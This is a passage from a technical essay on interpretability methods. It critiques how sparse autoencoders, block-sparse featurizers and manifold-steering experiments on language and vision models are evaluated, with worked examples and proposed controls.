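These figures make the SAEs look worse than they are, because the atoms in the strongest baseline can move. An atom that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen atoms did clearly worse on two of the measures, with an R² of 0.58 and an editing score of 0.57 to 0.62. But they matched the trained SAE at recognising concepts in one setting (0.70 for both), so a method can score well on that measure just by having many atoms. Korznikov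 and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

Heap and colleagues randomised the network instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model described each atom, and a model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were words that activated the atom. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest, the trained network scored more clearly above the random one. When the researchers replaced the input for every word with fresh noise, the scores fell close to chance.

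The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still passes on differences between its inputs, so an atom can respond reliably to the word "cat" even though the network has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues found that the number of different words that activate an atom did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Atoms in random networks usually responded to one word or a few, while in trained networks the range widened in deeper layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

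*SAEBench* (2025), which introduced a widely used set of SAE tests, reports that SAEs from a trained Pythia model clearly outperformed those from a random one on most tests that use labels, but only slightly on automatic descriptions. The random network's SAEs scored higher on one test, which checks whether removing a few atoms degrades only the intended concept. Simple classifiers also do worse on random networks, so the trained model's advantage may partly reflect how much information its layers contain.

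The right control for a ring of months depends on the claim being tested. Word embeddings already contain the ring, so it might well also appear in a network with trained embeddings and random later layers. If it did, the ring would still be real, but the result would undermine the claim that the later layers had learned it.

### Counting bits

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to send someone the activation vectors to a chosen accuracy. A method that has found real regularities should need fewer. Fel and colleagues add up four costs: which blocks are active, the coordinates within them, the error that remains, and the dictionary itself, shared among all the vectors. A coordinate with variance σ² costs about

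½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits

where δ is the tolerated error. If σ² is smaller than δ, the coordinate costs nothing.

Suppose one vector in ten contains a hue at (cos θ, sin θ), with a variance of 0.01 in a third direction. When a hue is present, the first two coordinates each have a variance of 0.5. If δ is 0.005, the average cost per vector is as follows.

| Directions in the block | Coordinates | Remaining error | Total |
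|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 bits | 1.66 bits | 1.99 bits |
| 2 | 0.66 bits | 0 | 0.66 bits |
| 3 | 0.71 bits | 0 | 0.71 bits |

Coordinates use bits only when the block is active, whereas the scheme has to allow for the remaining error in every vector, so the second direction is worth including. The third adds a few bits and saves none, because the wobble was already within the tolerated error.

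Blocks also shorten the description of what is active. Naming 4 of 1,000 blocks takes about 35 bits, while naming 12 of 3,000 separate atoms takes about 110.

To choose a tolerance, Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely. Performance on classification and segmentation barely dropped until R² fell below about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. At a tolerance of 20%, the Grassmannian variant had its shortest description with two to four directions per block, and the best number of directions fell as the number of blocks grew. Each comparison of block sizes kept the numbers of blocks and active blocks fixed, so the description was shorter because the remaining error was smaller, not because identifying the active blocks took fewer bits. They then used blocks of three directions for most of their work on DINOv3.

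The choice of three is not very firm. For the vanilla variant, the best block size was between one and three, and a BSF with a block size of one is an SAE. Fel and colleagues say that the minima are shallow and that they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

The shortest description might not use the network's own concepts. If two concepts nearly always occur together, merging them into one block saves bits. The number of bits also depends on how one measures error, so stretching an axis can change which description is shortest.

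### Agreement between methods

Räz recommends *robustness analysis*, an idea from population biology with the slogan "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". If several imperfect methods detect the same concept, confidence in it should rise, provided that the methods fail independently. Suppose two methods are each wrong about 20% of concepts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only 4%. If they are wrong about the same concepts, both are wrong about 20%, so the second method adds nothing.

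Räz thinks feature visualization and TCAV are independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence, because only feature visualization depends on optimising an image. But both require people to infer the concept from a few examples or images, so people could make the same mistake with both. He also accepts that agreement never confirms a concept absolutely and is only as good as the set of methods compared.

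Featurizers trained on the same reconstruction loss meet the condition poorly. SAEs and BSFs both minimise squared error, so both are likely to favour concepts that are common or add a lot of variance. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on directions that varied in how common they were, and all four missed mostly the rare ones. If four such SAEs all failed to recover a concept of a knight fork from a layer, that would be little more evidence of its absence than one SAE's failure. Agreement among the three BSF variants has the same weakness.

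The ring of months has better support. Researchers have found it by fitting calendar distances to a layer and have derived it from counts of words that occur together, and they have found similar rings in clusters of SAE atoms. An SAE's sparsity limit might create a false structure, and so might fitting a projection, but the calculation from word counts avoids both problems because it uses no activation vectors. The studies did not all examine the same layer of the same model, so they support the general pattern more strongly than they support any single map.

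Different measures can also rank the same SAEs differently. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests in *SAEBench*. Among four SAEs with very different designs, the rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44. Among four similar SAEs, the correlation was only 0.08, so which one looked best depended largely on the measure.

### Repeating the training

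A method should also recover the same map when it is rerun with a new random seed. In a large dictionary, nearly half the atoms did not reappear, but two runs can cover the same circle with differently placed atoms. It is therefore better to compare the subspaces or shapes that the runs recover than their individual atoms. Stability alone is not enough, because principal component analysis gives the same components every time and they seldom match concepts.

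The random seed can also change which method scores best. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. On nine of the measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. Even with a fixed SAE, repeating an evaluation can change its score. At one setting of the test that removes atoms, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to tell them apart reliably. At another setting of the same test, scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

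### Predicting values that a method has not seen

Researchers usually test a featurizer on vectors they held back from training, but those vectors contain concept values that the featurizer has already seen. Fel and colleagues, for example, tested on 100,000 new combinations of points from the same 128 shapes. A harder test would leave a range of values out of training. For the months, one could remove every text that mentions April from the featurizer's training data and then check where the featurizer places April.

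To test whether the months lie on a ring, the researcher has to predict April's position before looking at it. Rebuilding April's vector is not enough, because if the ring is flat, the directions for March and May span its plane, and adding the two in the right amounts gives April exactly. If the months are evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1, the midpoint between March and May is 0.87 from the centre, so a straight line between them puts April 0.13 too far in. A ring fitted to the other eleven months puts it in the right place.

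That difference is smaller than the scatter of weekdays in ordinary text, which was about 0.23 of the ring's radius, so a single sentence about April could not distinguish the two predictions. Averaging 100 independent sentences would reduce the scatter to about 0.02, which is small enough to show whether the ring's prediction is the better one.

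## Tests that move a model's activations through the space

If a map of a layer is right, a researcher should be able to use it to change what the model does. Moving an activation vector around the ring of weekdays should change the model's answer from, say, Monday to Tuesday, and moving it off the ring should make the output worse. A good fit shows only that the map describes the vectors, whereas an intervention also tests how the rest of the network responds to them.

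### The line and the arc

On a ring of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The arc between them passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 from the centre (cos 77°), where no day lies.

A model's output at that midpoint depends on how the days are arranged. Suppose the network scores each day by taking the dot product of the vector with that day's own vector, multiplies the scores by 10, and turns them into probabilities with a softmax. Halfway along the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday each get almost 50%. Halfway along the line, the probabilities are more spread out but the days still rank in the right order, with Tuesday and Wednesday at 40% each and Monday and Thursday at 9% each.

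Now suppose each day has its own perpendicular axis. Halfway along the line from Monday to Thursday, those two days get 49% each and Tuesday gets 0.3%. The answer jumps from Monday to Thursday without passing through Tuesday or Wednesday. Under this readout, a flat ring would give a blurred answer, so a jump means the days do not lie on one.

### A car on a hill

Goodfire ran a visual version of this test in May 2026, using mountain car, a simple simulation in which a car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next picture from the current one and an action, such as accelerating to the left. An encoder turns each picture into 64 numbers. The researchers grouped these vectors by the car's position, averaged each group and drew a smooth curve through the averages.

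They then moved the encoder's vector in 20 steps from one position in the valley to another near the top of the hill. Along the curve, the car in the predicted pictures moved smoothly up the hill. Along a straight line, the car blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end. Some straight lines happened to cross another part of the curve, and there the car appeared at the position corresponding to that point on the curve.

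*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* explains that the curve folds back on itself. The pictures of the car at the left-hand wall and at the goal are both distinctive, and their vectors are close together even though the positions are far apart. Straight-line distances between vectors therefore correlate at only 0.06 with the paper's measure of distance in behaviour, compared with 0.99 for distances along the curve.

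Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both of the correlated quantities come from the same activations. The researchers computed the "behaviour" by measuring the distance from the encoder's vector to the average vector for each position and converting the distances into probabilities. Only the predicted pictures are real output, and the paper shows them for readers to inspect but doesn't score them.

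### Steering a language model along a curve

The paper's main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of question, about weekdays, months, letters and ages. One age question is "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" The researchers reduced the activation vectors from layer 28 of 32 to 64 principal components, then averaged them for each possible answer. They drew a curve through these averages in the known order of the answers, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months.

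They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. When the answer is Friday, the model gives Friday most of the probability and spreads much of the rest over Thursday and Saturday. The average outputs for the seven days therefore form a loop too.

For every pair of answers, the researchers moved the activation from one to the other in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line. Near the middle, unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single value of the concept.

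To measure how far an output p was from the curve of ordinary outputs, they took the nearest point q on that curve and calculated

distance = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If p puts 100% on Monday and q puts 50% each on Monday and Tuesday, the distance is 0.35. The table gives the accumulated distance for each path.

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the curve of outputs and searching for activation vectors that would produce it. The last two columns give an R² for how closely a path follows the activation curve.

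| Task | Distance, steering along the curve | Distance, steering along a line | R² of the path found by the search | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve kept the output closer to normal in every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average.

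But the researchers partly built in the right order by drawing the curve through the days' average vectors in that order. Putting the average for Tuesday into a layer so near the output should make the model answer "Tuesday" even if the layer has no order of days at all. A curve drawn through Monday, Friday, Tuesday and so on would presumably make the model go through the days in that order, so only the stretches between the averages test the shape.

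The same problem affects the paper's comparison of lengths. For letters, length along the output curve has a correlation of 0.999 with length along the activation curve, but only 0.71 with straight-line distance. However, the length of a curve drawn from A to Z would grow by the same amount with each letter even if every letter had its own perpendicular axis and the vectors had no alphabetical order.

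The reverse test is harder to pass because the search can choose any vectors in a 32-dimensional space, whether or not they follow the curve. Its result is the best evidence in the paper that the shape itself matters. However, the R² does not measure departures from the curve in directions that the curve does not use, and it is below 0.5 when the concept is age.

The choice of layer also limits what these tests can show. Moving a vector in layer 28 changes an answer the model has already computed. Gupta and colleagues saw only stepwise changes when they steered weekdays in an early layer.

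The researchers obtained similar results for a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words that existed only in the prompt, much like the one Hosseini and colleagues used. This setting is useful because the model could not have learned the arrangement in training. By moving activations along a curved surface fitted to them, the researchers could shift the predicted position vertically or horizontally without affecting the other direction. When they moved activations along straight lines, the predicted position again jumped.

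In all these tasks, the answers are the concept's values, which have a known order. The paper leaves more abstract concepts, such as refusal and flattery, to later work. Nobody can list the values of those concepts in order beforehand, so one could not fit a curve in the same way.

### Predicting a series of numbers

*The Shape of Beliefs* studies a concept that never appears as a word in the model's output. Llama 3.2 1B has to infer the bell curve from which a series of numbers was drawn. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the bell curve. The paper calls the mean and standard deviation implied by these probabilities the model's belief. As the mean varies from 300 to 700, the activation vectors trace a curve in activation space, and varying the standard deviation gives a second curve.

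The researchers took vectors for a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and moved them towards those for a mean of 700. Steering along either a curve or a straight line raised the mean, but the curve kept the standard deviation fairly close to 100, while the straight line made the distribution much wider around 500. They show this in plots and give no overall error.

A straight path does not have to widen the distribution. If the two sets of probabilities were exact bell curves, averaging their logarithms would give

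√(p₃₀₀(x) · p₇₀₀(x)) ∝ exp(−(x − 500)² / (2 · 100²))

which is a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. Averaging the probabilities themselves would give a standard deviation of 224. The last step of a language model works on logarithms, so one might have expected the straight line to succeed. Its failure may come from the normalization before that step, or from probabilities that do not follow a bell curve far from the mean.

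In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700, and did not intervene. The model's mean moved quickly to the new value, but its standard deviation rose sharply and took about 300 tokens to settle. When the evidence changed, the model passed through wider distributions instead of following the curve of constant width, which complicates the idea that the curve is the natural route. A wide distribution halfway along a straight line is therefore not in itself a sign of damage. Checking for damage would require comparing the steered vectors with those that occur during a real switch.

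The switch also shows that the model doesn't simply pool all the numbers. Pooling would give a mean of only 336 after 100 of the new ones. The model moved much faster than that, and faster still when the series switched repeatedly.

Adding the two curves together does not produce a map of both properties. The researchers predicted the vector for a new mean and standard deviation by starting from the vector for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then adding the change along each curve. The predicted vectors did not match the real ones. A researcher who mapped each quality dimension separately and added the results would therefore get the wrong surface, even if both curves were accurate.

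The researchers also steered the model with their linear probes for the mean. When they followed a smooth path through the probes, the standard deviation stayed steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

An independent reproduction in May 2026 confirmed the main steering results. Steering along a straight line widened the distribution, while steering along the curve changed the mean with little effect on the width. Adding the two curves failed in the same way, and the errors grew with distance from the starting point.

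In the replication, blends of neighbouring probes resembled the real probe for the mean in between much less closely than the paper reports, even with the original team's published code. The paper also reports that the number of dimensions the probes span rises through the network and drops at the last layer. The drop disappeared when the replication used a different training algorithm for the probes, so it may be a property of the probes rather than the layer.

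### A benchmark for concepts with many values

Both studies steer along one kind of shape and compare it with a straight line. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) compares ten methods that assume different shapes. It covers six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, weekdays and years. For each example of a concept, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in a word such as "lion" or "Egypt", and the researchers recorded the activation vector just before that word.

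Each method uses vectors to find a region for the concept. The researchers then draw 30 random points from the region and use each one to steer the model while it responds to five unrelated instructions. If h is the model's own vector and s is the random point, the new vector is

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

They tuned the strength α beforehand and reduced it as the response went on. For the methods that find a single direction, they also tried the usual procedure of adding a vector to h, but the responses then tended to mention the same few examples.

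A language model gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, fluency and following the instruction. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measures diversity. It is high if the responses mention many different animals about equally often and cover mammals, birds, fish and the other categories.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, so a single low score pulls it down sharply. Without the diversity score, a method that always made the model write a fluent, relevant sentence about lions would get a perfect 2, even though it had found the concept of lions instead of animals. With a diversity score of 0, its final score is 0, and with a diversity score of 0.5, it is 1.14.

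The table gives the average scores for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the four models. A flat region here does not have to pass through the origin.

| Method or control | What it samples from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the averages of all examples | Flat region | 1.59 |
| Factor analysis | Flat region | 1.58 |
| Principal component analysis | Flat region | 1.58 |
| Linear classifier with few dimensions | Flat region | 1.56 |
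| Linear classifier | Flat region | 1.54 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | One region of the mixture | 1.40 |
| Control without learned directions | Cloud around the concept's average | 1.39 |
| Difference between the concept and other texts | One direction | 1.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Several atoms | 0.99 |
| Control without steering | Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for steering | One direction | 0.68 |

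The top five methods are effectively tied, since their scores differ by at most 0.05 and vary by more than that between splits of the data. The comparison with the mixture and the sparse autoencoder is uneven, because those two were trained on general text and the other methods were trained on sentences about the concept.

The most informative entry is the control without learned directions, which samples in every direction around the concept's average vector. It uses no information about the concept's shape, yet it beats every method that samples around the origin. When Appapogu and colleagues moved the flat regions to the origin, the regions' scores also fell. In this model, finding the right place in activation space matters more than finding the right directions. But the control did much worse in the other three models, so the directions matter there too.

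The tenth method, a smooth curve through the averages, works only for ordered concepts, and the researchers report its results for weekdays. In Gemma 3 27B it scored 1.93, ahead of the best flat region (1.84) and of asking in the prompt (1.87). In Qwen 3.5 4B it led the flat regions by only 0.01. In Llama 3.1 8B it scored 1.71, behind all five flat regions (1.75 to 1.81) and asking in the prompt (1.86). Across all six concepts, asking in the prompt beat every steering method in the larger models.

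The evidence for a curved shape is strongest for weekdays, so the curve's small and inconsistent advantage needs an explanation. One explanation is that the benchmark does not test the order of the days along the curve. It checks whether the responses mention days and whether all seven occur, but not whether a point near Tuesday makes the model mention Tuesday. If someone swapped Monday and Thursday on the curve, the seven days could occur just as often and the score would barely change. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a method has found a whole concept, but it is a poor test of whether the method has put the concept's values in the right places.

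### What a successful intervention proves

When steering works, the vectors contain something that later layers can use, but the model may not use it in the way the map suggests.

An intervention may change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose a researcher studies how three units in a model represent weekdays. Unit 1 stores the day, and later layers use it. Unit 2 also varies with the day, but later layers do not use it. Unit 3 has the same value in all ordinary text, although changing it would affect later layers. The researcher tests the direction that combines units 2 and 3 equally. The day can be read along this direction because of unit 2, and moving a vector along it changes the output because of unit 3. The direction therefore passes both tests, even though the model normally uses unit 1 for the day.

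Replacing most of a layer's vector with an average avoids this mistake, but it moves everything associated with the answer at once, so any part of it could be responsible for the effect. The interventions by Engels and colleagues on the weekday ring and by Gurnee and colleagues on the curve for line position are narrower and therefore more informative. Steering within a block of a block-sparse featurizer is similarly narrow.

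Steering between averages can also succeed when the curve between them is wrong. On the ideal ring, a path of straight lines from each day to the next is never farther from the arc than 10% of the radius, which is less than half the scatter of weekdays in ordinary text. The smooth changes along a fitted curve are therefore no reason to prefer it to a chain of short lines. When Appapogu and colleagues fitted their curve with some days missing, its scores for weekdays fell by 0.02 to 0.09 in the three models above. It is encouraging that the curve still worked, but a test of its shape would have to check whether each missing day appears at its predicted place.

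A shape can also be easy to read but have no effect, like the ring of months in word embeddings. Finding no effect is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may have changed the activations too little. *The Shape of Beliefs* mentions earlier work in which small steps had almost no influence on the output and large ones broke the model. The model may also have copied the information to a later token before the researcher intervened.

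*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* discusses a related warning by Sutter and colleagues that a researcher who allows units of any complexity can always find some that seem to explain the model. It suggests that fitting curves to naturally occurring activations helps rule out such solutions. This restricts where the curve can go, but the readable direction in the three-unit example also came from natural activations. The following controls address the problems more directly.

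| Problem | Control | Expected result if the map is right |
|---|---|---|
| The order comes from the way the researcher drew the curve | Draw a curve through the same averages in a scrambled order | Outputs between the averages are less natural than on the original curve |
| The exact shape makes no difference | Compare the curve with short straight lines, and leave some values out of the fitting | The curve is closer to normal outputs, and the missing values appear where it predicts |
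| Another part of the vector causes the effect | Move only the part on the map and keep the rest of the original vector | The answer still changes as predicted |
| The model does not normally use this route | Compare activations in later layers with those from ordinary text about the new value, and remove the structure without replacing it | The later activations match, and removal harms the tasks that need the concept |
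| Any disturbance of the same size would do as much damage | Move the vector equally far in random directions | Leaving the curve along the straight line causes a specific error, such as a jump between days |
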